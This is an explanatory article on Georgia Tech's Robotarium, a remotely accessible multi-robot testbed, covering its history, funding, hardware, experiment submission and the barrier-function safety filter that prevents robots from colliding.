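# Magnus Egerstedt and the Robotarium, Georgia Tech's remotely accessible multi-robot testbed

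## Why the Robotarium was built, who paid for it and what it consists of

The Robotarium is a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta where people anywhere can run their own programs on a team of real robots for free. Users upload their control code, the robots carry out the experiment, and the users receive the recorded data and a video. Roboticists call such a place a testbed, meaning a standing set of hardware and software on which different researchers test their methods. The Robotarium serves swarm robotics, the study of many robots that coordinate through simple, mostly local rules. It opened in August 2017.

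The Robotarium was conceived by Magnus Egerstedt, a Swedish-born control theorist. He works on the rules that each robot in a team should follow so that the team holds a formation, spreads over an area or gathers at one point. He joined Georgia Tech in 2001 and left in 2021 to become dean of engineering at the University of California, Irvine. In March 2026 he became chief academic officer of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Magnus Egerstedt named executive vice chancellor and provost* (2025) had announced the appointment in November 2025.

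### The case for a shared laboratory

Egerstedt complained that too few researchers could do experiments. In ASME's *Accessible Robotics Swarm*, an interview from before the Robotarium opened in 2017, he said that fewer than ten robotics laboratories in the world did work that mattered, although far more people were studying swarms. He attributed the difference to money and staff.

In *Robotarium*, a recorded talk, Egerstedt (2020) explained where the money for multi-robot experiments goes. He showed a video of 12 robots moving in formation, then listed what it didn't show: graduate students and postdocs standing by in case something went wrong, a motion-capture system, and other sensors and cameras. Without these resources, a theorist with a good idea can publish a proof or a simulation but can't test the idea on real robots.

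He was also irritated that his group was writing the same device drivers and planning algorithms as a colleague's group at MIT, and that the robots in his own laboratory were moving less than 5% of the time, by his casual count. Robots that stand idle for most of the day could serve other people at little extra cost in hardware. Physicists already shared their most expensive machines, and he told ASME that he had taken the Large Hadron Collider as his model.

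The weak point in this reasoning is labor. *GTernal*, the paper by Kim, Davis and colleagues on the laboratory's current robot, points out that somebody has to switch each robot on, charge it, load the code, put it in its starting place and collect it afterwards. Sharing a laboratory concentrates these chores at the host institution, and much of the Robotarium's engineering is an attempt to automate them.

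Egerstedt's group had first tried making the robots cheap. Pickem and Lee (2015), in *The GRITSBot in its Natural Habitat*, presented a miniature robot that small laboratories could afford in quantity. Cheap robots help, but each laboratory must still build and maintain its own testbed. Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues (2016), in *The Robotarium*, therefore made the same robot accessible through a web page.

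The survey in Pickem and colleagues' paper lists several earlier testbeds with remote access, among them Mobile Emulab, a network of mobile robots. Most of the educational ones offered only a few machines, and one offered a single humanoid. Georgia Tech's (2017) description of the Robotarium as the nation's first remote robotics lab therefore seems inconsistent with the survey. Pickem and colleagues make a narrower and more believable claim to novelty, which is that the Robotarium accepts research code from untrusted users and has built-in protection against damage. Egerstedt said in 2020 that the history of robotics was full of remotely accessible robots that no one ever used, and that he had begged friends to become his first users.

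### The grants, and the problem of upkeep

Egerstedt took the idea to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), whose Major Research Instrumentation program pays for research equipment. In its papers, the team credits two NSF awards, numbers 1531195 and 1544332. Georgia Tech's *New Lab to Give Nation’s Researchers Remote Access to Robots* (January 2016) gave their total as $2.5 million but did not give the amount of each. It also said that the university would turn a classroom into the laboratory and use one of the awards to make open access safe and secure.

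The security award is number 1544332, "Safe and Secure Open-Access Multi-Robot Systems". CPS-VO, an online hub for research on computer-controlled physical systems, gives its term as October 1, 2015 to September 30, 2019. The award paid more for research than for equipment: methods to keep robots from colliding, mathematical checks on safety-critical code, and defenses against attacks from one machine on another. In *Safe and Secure Open-Access Multi-Robot Systems*, Egerstedt, Aaron Ames and colleagues list a principal investigator for each specialty: Ames for collision avoidance, Raheem Beyah for cybersecurity, Eric Feron for formal verification and Egerstedt for multi-robot control. By elimination, award 1531195 is the instrumentation grant Egerstedt had pitched.

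A third contribution came from the Office of Naval Research through DURIP, a defense program for university research instruments. The 2016 announcement attributes the whole $2.5 million to the NSF, but Maderer (2017), in *Robotarium*, Georgia Tech's feature for the launch, calls the laboratory a $2.5 million facility with money from the NSF and the Navy. If the earlier figure is right, the Navy's grant brought the total above $2.5 million. Either way, $2.5 million is a poor guide to what a copy of the room would cost, since part of the NSF money went to research on security.

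None of this money was for maintenance. An instrumentation grant pays for building a machine, but motors wear out, batteries age and somebody has to answer users' emails for as long as the service runs. The usual way to cover such costs is to charge a fee, which would bring back the barrier the laboratory was meant to remove. "It's hard to run a business on free," Egerstedt said. He proposed that companies that make money from their experiments pay something, and that researchers who write the Robotarium into their own grant applications include a sum for its support. In the meantime he was adding the Robotarium to every grant proposal he wrote, which he admitted was no long-term solution. He knew of an older remote laboratory, for wireless networking at Rutgers University, that had the same difficulty.

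That stopgap depended on one professor's fundraising, and the professor left Georgia Tech the following year.

### From a tabletop to a room

The prototype fitted on a table and had an arena of 130 by 90 cm. Its robots, called GRITSBots, were 3 cm across, weighed 60 grams and drove on two wheels. Pickem and colleagues put the cost at about $60 for a robot built from parts or $100 for one bought ready-made. A GRITSBot could reach 10 cm per second and run for up to 40 minutes on a charge. The team had up to 20 of them, though *The Robotarium*, a later project poster by Wilson, Glotfelter and colleagues, gives the table's capacity as 15.

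A single webcam hung overhead and tracked the robots by ArUco tags, printed square markers that software can tell apart. The server depended on this camera for nearly everything. The server itself ran the user's code and steered the robots by radio, sending each one a speed and a turning rate. The GRITSBots had no distance sensors at the time, so the server used their tracked positions to calculate what such sensors would have measured. This allowed users to run algorithms that assume each robot sees only its neighbors.

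At one stage the robots charged by docking against a metal rail. According to Maderer, a group of them once converged on the same charging station, short-circuited on the rail and sprayed sparks across the room. The team changed to wireless charging under the Qi standard, which many phones also use. A coil in the arena passes power to a coil on the robot, with no exposed metal. The robots can then recharge between experiments without a person's help.

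The full-size laboratory opened on August 22, 2017, in a 725-square-foot room in Georgia Tech's Van Leer Building, behind a large window so that passers-by could watch. Its centerpiece was a white 12-by-14-foot arena (about 3.7 by 4.3 m) that resembled a small hockey rink, with charging slots along the edge. Maderer gives its capacity as up to 80 rolling robots. Vicon's *Georgia Tech Helps to Bring Robotics to the Masses* (2018), published nine months later, gives a figure of up to 50, with a goal of 100, so the larger numbers probably reflect how many robots the arena could hold more than how many were running.

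According to a marketing article by Vicon, which makes motion-capture equipment, the webcam was replaced because an ordinary camera cannot track dozens of small, fast robots accurately, and users wanted data good enough to publish. The eight infrared cameras that replaced it detect small balls on top of the robots. The balls are arranged differently on each one, so the system can determine each robot's position, heading and identity at once. Sean Wilson, then the laboratory's director of operations, said the system was precise to less than a millimeter.

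Wilson, Glotfelter and colleagues (2021) report in *The Robotarium* that the team automated the laboratory and designed a new robot because submissions were increasing. The new robot, the GRITSBot X, was larger, and years of revision turned it into today's GTernal. Kim and colleagues describe several problems with miniature robots. Their tiny motors pick up dust from the floor and fail early, and a surface that is slightly uneven or has settled over time pulls them off course. The worst problem for an unattended laboratory is that a robot with a weak motor is less certain to get on and off the arena or reach its charger, and wireless charging works only if the two coils line up closely.

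A GTernal is 11 cm wide and has a top speed of roughly 26 cm per second. It runs for about three hours on a charge and has a small onboard computer, a camera and seven distance sensors. It costs about $370, six times the price of a GRITSBot, though leaving out the distance sensors saves about $100. Low prices were important when every laboratory had to buy its own swarm, because they determined which laboratories could afford to take part. With one laboratory serving everybody, breakdowns matter more than the price of each robot. Kim and colleagues compare the GTernal with robots of similar size, such as the Khepera IV at about $3,100, few of which can charge themselves.

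The Robotarium's small size limits how many robots it can run at once. Kim and colleagues give the testbed's dimensions as 3.2 by 2 m, well under half the area of the 2017 rink, though one figure may cover the whole rink and the other only the floor open to experiments. Either way, a user today can expect to run tens of robots at most, rather than the hundred mentioned in early announcements.

### The flying robots

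The Robotarium was also meant to include aircraft. In January 2016 Georgia Tech expected it to have up to 100 "ground and aerial" robots. At the launch, Maderer wrote that quadcopters, small helicopters with four rotors, would be flying remote experiments within a few weeks, with a retractable net to catch strays. The team demonstrated a formation of quadcopters at the open house, but in May 2018 Vicon still described them as a future addition.

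Egerstedt recalled that the laboratory started with both air and ground robots, that things kept falling out of the air, and that many robots broke early on. His students later gave the quadcopters the same kind of collision protection as the ground robots. The team also wrote a simulator for outside users, in which a program can set only a target position for each quadcopter and the laboratory's controller flies it. However, the undated code page of the Robotarium's *quadtarium-python-simulator* marks the quadcopters "COMING SOON", and the recent papers from the laboratory and its users concern only wheeled robots. The quadcopters did fly, but the Robotarium seems never to have offered them as a regular public service.

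### Two models of a robot

Anyone who writes code for the Robotarium has to choose how to describe a robot mathematically, and the choice comes down to two models. The simpler is the single-integrator model, which treats the robot as a point that can move at once in any commanded direction:

dp/dt = u

Here p is the robot's position on the floor and u is the velocity the user asks for. If the program commands 10 cm per second to the left, the point moves left at 10 cm per second. Much of swarm theory uses this model because it keeps the proofs manageable.

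A robot with two wheels cannot obey such a command, for the same reason that a car cannot slide sideways into a parking space. The unicycle model describes what it can do, which is drive forward or backward and turn:

dx/dt = v cos θ,  dy/dt = v sin θ,  dθ/dt = ω

The position is now (x, y), θ is the direction the robot faces, v is its forward speed and ω is its turning rate. The user controls only v and ω, so the robot can move only along its current heading.

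The Robotarium supplies a translation from one model to the other. The version that Kim and colleagues use for the GTernal controls an imaginary point a short distance l in front of the robot, which can move sideways even though the robot's center cannot. Suppose the robot faces along the x-axis, l is 5 cm, and the program commands a velocity of 10 cm per second directly to the left. The translation sets v to zero and ω to 10/5 = 2 radians per second, so the robot turns on the spot and the point swings left at the commanded speed. As the robot turns to face left, its forward speed increases and its turning slows. A smaller l keeps the point closer to the robot but requires sharper turns.

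This translation lets theorists submit algorithms written for points. Two of the first outside experiments used such algorithms, one from the University of Texas at Dallas on formations and one from the University of Illinois on robots gathering at a single place. The translation also means that the robot's body never moves quite as the equations describe.

### Who runs it now

The laboratory has kept running since its founder left. The clearest evidence of who looks after it is Kim and colleagues' paper, from April 2024 or later. Its senior authors are Samuel Coogan, of Georgia Tech, and Sean Wilson, now at the Georgia Tech Research Institute, the university's applied-research arm. The paper describes a three-day trial in which the GTernals carried out 211 experiments from the Robotarium's users.

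Outside researchers were still publishing results from the Robotarium in September 2025, when *Policy Gradient with Self-Attention for Model-Free Distributed Nonlinear Multi-Agent Games* (2025) reported a game of pursuit and evasion between two teams of three robots. The paper describes a fleet of 20 robots, each with a radius of 0.11 m. That radius may be wrong, because the GTernal's builders give 11 cm as its full width. The Robotarium's code page for its MATLAB simulator also has a notice asking users to update their programs for the "brand new GTernals".

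## How to prepare, submit and run an experiment

In his 2020 talk, Egerstedt explained step by step how to run an experiment. The code repositories, which the team has updated since, give the current software requirements.

### Registering and getting the simulator

Users first create an account. In 2016, according to Pickem and colleagues, people had to apply for access, and the team screened every applicant by hand. In Egerstedt's 2020 description, users register on the website and go straight to the simulator, with no screening step. Both versions of the simulator are also in public code repositories, so anyone can try one before registering.

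The Robotarium's simulator has one version in MATLAB, a commercial language for numerical computing, and another in Python, which is free. The MATLAB version works with release 2014b and later. Its collision-avoidance functions call quadprog, a solver from MATLAB's Optimization Toolbox. Users must run init.m first so that MATLAB can find the simulator's folders. The Python version needs Python 3.10 or later and three add-on packages. Users should install it from the repository, because the package on PyPI, Python's public download index, is an old version with instructions for Python 3.5.

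Experiments can now be written in Python or MATLAB, so older advice to translate everything into MATLAB is out of date. Kim and colleagues describe a laboratory computer that runs either language, and the Python repository lists the packages that submissions may use. The Robotarium team archived its first Python simulator in October 2018 and replaced it, but in 2020 Egerstedt still described uploads as MATLAB scripts. In *ROS2 Robotarium*, a discussion on a robotics forum, one user complained that the real testbed accepted only MATLAB, so Python programs had to be rewritten.

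Egerstedt first expected to use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a set of software tools with which many robotics laboratories connect sensors, motors and control programs. It seemed a more natural choice for robots than MATLAB, but many of his early users were control theorists who already worked in MATLAB. Biologists studying social insects, social scientists and applied mathematicians also used the testbed, and they did not want to program in C++, one of the main languages for ROS. MATLAB made sense for a laboratory that was short of users, but it was less suitable for people who train robots by machine learning, since their usual tools are in Python.

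### Writing the script

MathWorks' *Robotarium Beginner Tutorials* (2018) lists three introductory exercises from the Robotarium's website: driving a robot to a point, controlling its velocity and driving it in circles. After those, a good first experiment with a team is average consensus, in which each robot moves toward its neighbors until all of them agree on a meeting place. The rule for robot i is

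u_i = k Σ (x_j − x_i)

The sum covers the robot's neighbors j, x is a position, u_i is the velocity the script requests, and k is a gain that sets the speed. The script follows the outline Egerstedt showed in his talk. The function names in the skeleton below are descriptive placeholders, and the working names are in the simulator's examples folder.

```
N = 3                               # number of robots
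k = 0.1                             # gain
neighbors = {1: [2,3], 2: [1,3], 3: [1,2]}

start_arena(N)
repeat 1000 times:
    poses = read_poses()            # x, y and heading
    x = points_ahead(poses)         # point 5 cm in front of each robot
    for each robot i:
        u[i] = k * sum(x[j] - x[i] for j in neighbors[i])
    v, omega = convert(u, poses)    # single-integrator to unicycle
    send(v, omega)
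```

Suppose all three robots face right, along the x-axis, and the points 5 cm in front of them are at (−0.6, 0), (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6), in meters. For robot 1, the difference to robot 2 is (1.2, 0) and the difference to robot 3 is (0.6, 0.6), which add up to (1.8, 0.6). Without a gain, the commanded speed would be 1.9 meters per second, seven times the top speed of a GTernal. A gain of 0.1 reduces it to 0.19 meters per second.

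| Robot | Sum of differences (m) | u (m/s) | Forward speed v (m/s) | Turning rate ω (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.8, 0.6) | (0.18, 0.06) | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| 2 | (−1.8, 0.6) | (−0.18, 0.06) | −0.18 | 1.2 |
| 3 | (0, −1.2) | (0, −0.12) | 0 | −2.4 |

Robot 2 has to go left while facing right, so it starts by reversing. Robot 3 turns on the spot. Robot 1 needs some of its wheel speed for turning. Its outer wheel runs at about 25 cm per second, just under the maximum of 26, so a much larger gain would require more speed than the motors can deliver.

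At the prototype's rate of 30 updates per second, robot 1's point moves 6 mm to the right and 2 mm up in one step, to (−0.594, 0.002). The average of the three points stays at (0, 0.2) because the three velocities add to zero. Each point covers 1% of its remaining distance to that average per step, so the distance halves about every 2.3 seconds.

The list of neighbors affects how fast this happens. If robots 1 and 3 could not see each other and both relied on robot 2, the slowest part of the disagreement would fade at a third of the rate. *Teaching by Practice the Basis of Consensus for Multi-Agent Systems* (Bertrand, Stoica Maniu and Vlad, 2021) describes a French graduate course in which students compare the results of different neighbor graphs. The students simulate ideal points, then wheeled robots, and then submit the script to the Robotarium. For the real run, they change only some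 parameters, mainly the gain, to stay within the robots' speed limits.

In both the wheeled simulation and the real run, the four robots in the course's example never quite reached consensus. The equations bring points to one place, but robots have width, and the Robotarium's safety filter stops them before they touch. A script that ends only when the distances reach zero will therefore run until its time is up.

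Scripts can also include virtual environments. An overhead projector can display a scene on the arena floor, and the central computer calculates what the robots would detect if the projected obstacles were solid. According to Egerstedt, users have projected ant hives, road networks and rows of corn.

### How closely the simulator matches the robots

A perfect unicycle would do exactly what the script commands, and the prototype's GRITSBots did not. Pickem and colleagues measured the difference by recording the robots' motion and comparing the observed velocities with those the unicycle model predicted. They used 30,000 data points and linear regression, a standard method of finding the multiplier that fits best, to get one coefficient for each line of the model:

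dx/dt = 0.8645 v cos θ,  dy/dt = 0.8119 v sin θ,  dθ/dt = 0.4640 ω

A robot commanded to drive along the x-axis at 10 cm per second therefore moved at about 8.6 cm per second in the simulator. One commanded to turn at 1 radian per second turned at less than half that rate. The difference between the first two coefficients is odd, since a robot's speed shouldn't depend on which way it faces in the room. The difference may come from the camera's calibration or a slight slope in the table. It also makes a simulated robot driving diagonally drift almost two degrees off its heading, which a true unicycle cannot do.

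The team then had a GRITSBot follow a series of waypoints, both in simulation and on the table, and found an average difference of 5.2 mm. That is about a sixth of the robot's width. The formula for the error matters here:

E = (1/T) ∫ min_τ |x_sim(τ) − x(t)| dt

For each moment t of the real run, of length T, the measure takes the distance from the real robot to the nearest point on the simulated path, regardless of the time τ at which the simulated robot was there. The test shows that the real robot stayed close to the predicted line, but it does not measure timing. A robot that drove the same line at half the speed would score zero, and so would one that stopped halfway. Waypoint following also makes the test easier to pass, because the controller keeps steering the robot back toward the next point and so corrects for many of the model's errors. An algorithm that depends on several robots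 arriving at the same moment could fail in ways this measure would not detect.

The coefficients and the 5 mm figure are for the GRITSBot, and Kim and colleagues report no equivalent measurement for the GTernal. Bertrand and colleagues, who used four robots from between those two generations, found the real paths very close to the simulated ones, though they compared plots and gave no figure for the error. An older version of the Robotarium's MATLAB page also carried a warning that the gains in its utilities had changed with the GRITSBot X. A script tuned for one generation of robots needs to be tested again on the next.

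### Submitting the script and waiting in the queue

A user, Rajasekhar, wrote in 2019 that the upload form was under a "new experiment" tab, with space for a description and instructions for running the code. The laboratory then checks the script automatically before it runs on a robot.

In 2016 this check was elaborate. The server ran each submission 50 times in simulation, with random errors in the robots' motion, their starting positions and the camera's readings. It added up the kinetic energy that the robots lost in collisions and turned the total into a safety score:

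S = 1 − D/D_max

D is the average damage and D_max is the most the team would accept. A script with no collisions scores 1, and one whose average damage equals D_max scores 0. If the whole team and each individual robot scored above 0, the script could run without the safety filter that otherwise corrects dangerous commands.

By 2020, Egerstedt was describing "rudimentary checks" of submitted scripts for runtime errors and other problems. The safety filter was on for every experiment unless the user convinced the staff, through simulation or by email, that it was safe without the filter. Scripts that pass the checks join a queue, and the laboratory takes them in the order they arrive.

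The wait varies by season. Rajasekhar cited the website's estimate of a few days. Egerstedt noticed that submissions rose sharply before the deadlines of the two main robotics conferences, ICRA and IROS, and during large class projects, so a user with a deadline should submit early. Maintenance can add to the delay. The builders wrote on Robohub, a robotics news site, that a typical maintenance session took two to eight hours, at a time when the laboratory ran only one or two experiments a day.

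### Setting up the robots and running the code

When an experiment's turn comes, the robots are on their chargers at the edge of the arena. According to Kim and colleagues, the robots needed for the experiment first drive straight forward at full speed for a fixed time to clear the chargers. Each then steers toward the starting position and heading that the script specifies, or toward random ones if it specifies none. The safety filter is on, and if robots block one another, the program sends the stuck ones to a random point for a while before they try again.

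The user's script then starts running on the central computer, as it did on the prototype. The computer sends the robots their commands over Wi-Fi, and each robot's electronics only have to turn its wheels at the right speed. Pickem and colleagues chose this arrangement because it makes data easier to record and one computer with access to every robot's position can guarantee safety and handle maintenance. The script runs in the same building as the robots, so a slow internet connection at the user's end does not affect the experiment. The team ruled out live remote control for security reasons.

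Wi-Fi is unlikely to limit the number of robots. Pickem and colleagues calculated a theoretical maximum of 18,000, assuming each robot uses 3 kilobytes per second on a 54-megabit-per-second network. They seem to have confused bits with bytes. The correct result is 2,250, which is still far more than the arena can hold.

Central execution limits what an experiment can test. In the consensus example, the program has the positions of all three robots, and only the list of neighbors prevents it from using a non-neighbor's position to control robot 1. Such an experiment tests whether a local rule works on physical robots, but not whether the robots could sense one another or exchange messages reliably enough to follow the rule on their own.

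### Returning to the chargers

After the run, each robot drives to a point near its charger with the safety filter on. The program then switches the filter off, because the chargers stand side by side and the filter would push neighboring robots away from their places. The robot drives to the recorded position of its charging coil. If the battery doesn't begin to charge, the robot returns to the approach point and tries again, aiming at a slightly different spot drawn at random from a normal distribution centered on the recorded position. Varying the target helps because the recorded position, the tracking and the motors can all be slightly off.

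Three early trials with GRITSBots had already shown that unattended charging could work, though none lasted more than four hours. Three robots docked 408 times in all, and people had to step in three times because a robot's onboard software had frozen.

In Kim and colleagues' three-day trial of the GTernals, ten robots carried out 453 experiments. Users submitted 211 of them, and the other 242 were default experiments that the laboratory ran whenever the queue was empty. In the default experiments, the robots either spread out to cover an area or swapped places on a circle. If too few robots had enough charge for the next experiment, the program let them charge for five minutes and checked again.

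People had to intervene six times, or about once in 75 experiments, each time because a robot had failed to charge. Kim and colleagues traced these failures to tracking errors caused by work on the building. One failure, about 30 hours in, went unattended for three hours. The robot's battery ran flat, and all experiments stopped until somebody came. The retries can't help a robot dock if the tracking system gives the wrong position.

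The result roughly matches a much longer record. In 2021 Wilson and colleagues reported that 0.76% of 3,402 submissions over a year, or about 26, had failed and needed a person to fix the problem. Both figures measure whether the laboratory kept running, not how many users got the behavior they wanted. The three-day test also suggests that waits can be short outside busy periods, since more than half of the experiments ran only because no user was waiting.

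### Getting the results, and what can go wrong

The user gets the data and video, along with any other sensor measurements requested in the script. The builders wrote on Robohub that complex experiments may need a few rounds of simulation and deployment. The table lists the most likely problems. Some of the signs it gives are inferred from how the system works.

| Problem | How it shows | Remedy |
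|---|---|---|
| The script uses a Python package the laboratory doesn't support | It runs at home but stops with an import error at the Robotarium | Check libraries.txt in the repository, or ask the team there to add the package |
| The script has a bug or dates from an older simulator | It fails the automatic check, or the robots turn too sharply or too slowly | Compare it with the current examples |
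| The gain is too high | The real robots lag behind the simulated ones | Lower the gain |
| The script waits for robots to meet exactly | They stop a short distance apart and the run uses up its time | End the run at a set distance or number of steps |
| The safety filter changes the commands | Paths bend, or robots stand still short of their goals | Start the robots farther apart or move their goals |
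| The tracking system loses a robot | The recorded position jumps or freezes | Check the video and run the experiment again |
| Too few robots have enough charge | The experiment starts late | Ask for fewer robots |

A bent path can come from the safety filter, a weak motor or the algorithm itself, and the video alone may not show which. Users who save the velocities requested in their script, along with the robots' positions, are more likely to find the cause.

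## How the safety layer stops robots from colliding

Soon after the Robotarium opened, its users started breaking robots, mostly by driving them into each other or into the edge of the arena. Collision avoidance is one of the oldest problems in robotics. When Egerstedt searched Google Scholar for it, he got about 323,000 results. He said in his 2020 talk that none of them worked, but admitted that his group hadn't tried them all.

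He gave three reasons why the standard methods didn't fit. First, the robots are packed closely together, and a common method, which treats them as repelling each other with a force proportional to 1/distance², pushes too hard at short range. Most methods also assume that the other robot won't adjust its path, so only one of the two can make room, whereas at the Robotarium both can. Finally, it is easier to steer a robot around an obstacle if you know where it is going, but the laboratory runs strangers' code without information about what the robots are supposed to achieve.

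Egerstedt's group put a filter between the user's script and the robots. At every time step, the filter checks the requested velocities against a set of safety limits. If the request is safe, the filter passes it through unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the nearest safe velocities.

### Turning a distance into a speed limit

The version that Pickem and colleagues describe uses the single-integrator model, in which a command is simply a velocity. For two robots at positions x_i and x_j, they define

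h = ‖x_i − x_j‖² − D²

The function h is positive when the robots' centers are farther apart than D, the smallest distance allowed, and negative when they are closer. Control theorists call such a function a control barrier function.

A filter could wait until h reached zero and then stop both robots, but they would arrive there at full speed. The Robotarium's filter limits how quickly h can fall:

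dh/dt ≥ −γh

The constant γ is a rate per second. The smaller h gets, the more slowly it is allowed to fall, and at zero it cannot fall at all. If the robots approach as fast as this condition permits, dh/dt equals −γh, so h at time t is h(0)e^(−γt), which shrinks but never reaches zero. Any slower approach keeps h above that curve. Two robots that start a safe distance apart therefore stay a safe distance apart. If a disturbance pushes them too close, h is negative and −γh is positive, so the condition requires them to move apart.

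Differentiating h turns the condition into a limit on the two velocities u_i and u_j:

2(x_i − x_j)·(u_i − u_j) ≥ −γh

The tracking system supplies the positions, so the velocities are the only unknowns, and the inequality is linear in them. Each pair of robots adds one inequality. The walls add more, built from functions such as (B_r − x)(x − B_l), which is positive when the robot is between the left wall at B_l and the right wall at B_r. The set of inequalities is called a safety barrier certificate.

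Many combinations of velocities usually satisfy the certificate. The filter chooses among them by solving a quadratic program:

minimize Σ ‖u_i − û_i‖², subject to all the inequalities and the robots' speed limit

Here û_i is the velocity that the user's script requested for robot i. The solution is the safe set of commands with the smallest total squared change from the requested velocities. It depends only on the current positions and requests, so the filter needs no information about the user's goal.

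### Two robots meeting head-on

Suppose D is 8 cm and the script drives two robots straight at each other at 0.1 m/s. If they are a distance d apart and each moves at speed v, then dh/dt is −4dv, and the condition becomes

v ≤ γ(d² − D²)/(4d)

When the robots are 20 cm apart and γ = 1 per second, the speed limit is (0.04 − 0.0064)/0.8 = 0.042 m/s. The table gives the speed of each robot at several distances.

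| Distance between centers (cm) | Speed with γ = 1 (m/s) | Speed with γ = 10 (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 0.042 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.090 |
| 9 | 0.005 | 0.047 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Pickem and colleagues promise to modify commands only when a collision is imminent, but the choice of γ determines what counts as imminent. With γ = 1, the filter starts to slow the robots when they are about 42 cm apart, nearly half the width of the prototype's table. With γ = 10, it starts only when they are about 10 cm apart.

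A high γ interferes less with the user's code but leaves less time to recover from a fault. Suppose the robots are 10 cm apart when the radio link fails for half a second, and they keep moving at their last commanded speed. They would close 0.9 cm with γ = 1, but 9 cm with γ = 10, and since a GRITSBot is 3 cm wide, they would crash in the second case.

### Deadlock

The two robots in this example never get past each other, a situation called deadlock. They creep toward a separation of 8 cm and stay there, while the script keeps commanding 0.1 m/s straight ahead. The filter would allow sideways motion, but the script doesn't command any, so the nearest safe command is to stand still.

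Real robots rarely line up so exactly. The filter removes only the part of the motion that brings the robots closer, so a robot slightly to one side of the other keeps a small sideways velocity and slides around it. By the equations above, an offset of 1 mm at a separation of 8 cm is enough to bring the two side by side in about two seconds. In his talk, Egerstedt showed 35 robots that all had to drive through the same point in the middle of the arena, and they spiraled around it without being programmed to.

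Robots can't slide past each other when other robots or a wall block the way. The abstract of a Carnegie Mellon University talk, *PhD Speaking Qualifier*, attributes deadlocks under such controllers to geometric symmetry in the robots' positions. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, suggest breaking the symmetry with a traffic rule. If a single neighbor blocks a robot, their method adds a small push to the left of its intended direction. If two neighbors wedge it in, the method loosens the limit on the left and tightens the one on the right. Stuck robots then circle each other clockwise. They chose a consistent rule because random pushes might leave the robots still working against each other. The rule can't help a robot whose constraints leave it no room to move, and it doesn't rule out livelock, where robots keep moving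 but never finish the task.

The Robotarium sends stuck robots to random points when it sets up experiments and returns robots to their chargers. In Kim and colleagues' procedure, a robot counts as stuck if it has not reached its goal and has moved less than a set distance within a set time. The point can be anywhere in the arena, and a long detour is more likely than a small push to separate two robots. In the three-day trial, deadlock never required a person to step in.

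The laboratory can do this because it chose those goals itself. During a user's experiment, a random trip across the arena would ruin the data, and a robot standing still may be doing what the user intended. Users therefore have to handle deadlocks in their own code.

Recent research has looked for less disruptive remedies for deadlock. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) adds an indicator that turns deadlock resolution on for an individual robot when needed and off afterwards. In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) specify how readily each robot yields to each of the others and derive conditions under which deadlock cannot occur. They tested the method in simulation. The conditions also apply to the controller that generates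 the original commands. At the Robotarium, that controller is the user's script, and because the lab accepts any script, it can't assume the conditions will be met.

### Computing the safe commands in time

The prototype's camera updated 30 times a second, which left about 33 milliseconds for each solution. The work grows quickly with team size, since 10 robots form 45 pairs and 100 robots form 4,950. Pickem and colleagues timed one large quadratic program for the whole team and compared it with a decentralized version, in which each robot has its own small program. Each robot handles part of each constraint and considers only neighbors within 20 cm. The researchers calculated that there can be at most 26 such neighbors.

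| Robots | One program for the team (ms) | Decentralized, per robot (ms) | Decentralized, all robots on one computer (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 40 | 11.6 | 3.5 | 140 |
| 100 | 78.0 | 5.4 | 540 |

The last column is the per-robot time multiplied by the number of robots. Pickem and colleagues conclude that the decentralized filter could update 100 robots 185 times a second, but that would require every robot to solve its own program as fast as their desktop computer did. The desktop had a 3.6 GHz processor, while the chip on a GRITSBot ran at 160 MHz. The Robotarium uses a single central computer, on which the team-wide program is faster at every team size they tested. That program is too slow for 100 robots but more than fast enough for 40, and the present arena holds tens of robots at most.

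Decentralizing the filter also makes it more cautious. Wang and colleagues found that without central coordination, the robots have to start avoiding each other earlier, and they took longer to swap places in simulation.

### The safety score

The filter was already the default in 2016, but users could avoid it if their script scored well enough in the 50 simulations. The first version of this score, in Pickem, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium*, gave 1 to a script without collisions. It gave 0 only if every robot was colliding at every time step, with its maximum speed directed straight into the contact. That worst case is so extreme that a script could cause many crashes and still score close to 1. The later version, based on lost kinetic energy, calculates the damage to each robot as

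D_i ≈ Σ I_i (m/2)[v²(now) − v²(next step)]

In this formula, D is damage, I_i is 1 during a collision and 0 otherwise, m is the robot's mass, and v is its speed.

The paper's example of the energy lost in a collision seems to be wrong. A 60-gram robot that hits a wall at 0.1 m/s and stops loses ½ × 0.06 × 0.1² = 0.0003 joules, or 300 microjoules. A footnote gives the maximum loss as 9.9 microjoules, about 30 times less. Multiplying 300 by 0.033, the length of one time step in seconds, gives exactly 9.9, so the footnote may include the time step by mistake. Pickem and colleagues do not state the damage threshold they used. If they based it on the footnote, the test was about 30 times as strict as they intended, unless the software contained the same error.

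Even with the right energy, the score gives weaker protection than the filter. If a script causes a crash in one run out of a hundred, there is a 60% chance that 50 simulations will show no crash. The earlier paper argues that in a laboratory that runs around the clock, even a small probability of collision eventually leads to one.

### When the guarantee can fail

The proof that h stays positive assumes that the robots move as modeled, that tracking and communication work, and that the quadratic program has a solution. Each assumption can fail, and researchers have worked on remedies for all three.

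The robots don't always move as commanded, because wheels slip and commands get lost on the way. In *Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed* (2019), Emam, Glotfelter and Egerstedt wrote that collisions were still occurring with the filter on, and that a person had to mark the affected experiments to run again. They assumed that each wheel could turn up to 5 radians per second faster or slower than commanded, a fifth of its maximum speed, and required the robots to stay safe under the worst combination of errors. There are infinitely many possible combinations, but their effect on h is linear, so the filter has to check only the four extremes: both wheels fast, both slow, left fast and right slow, or the reverse.

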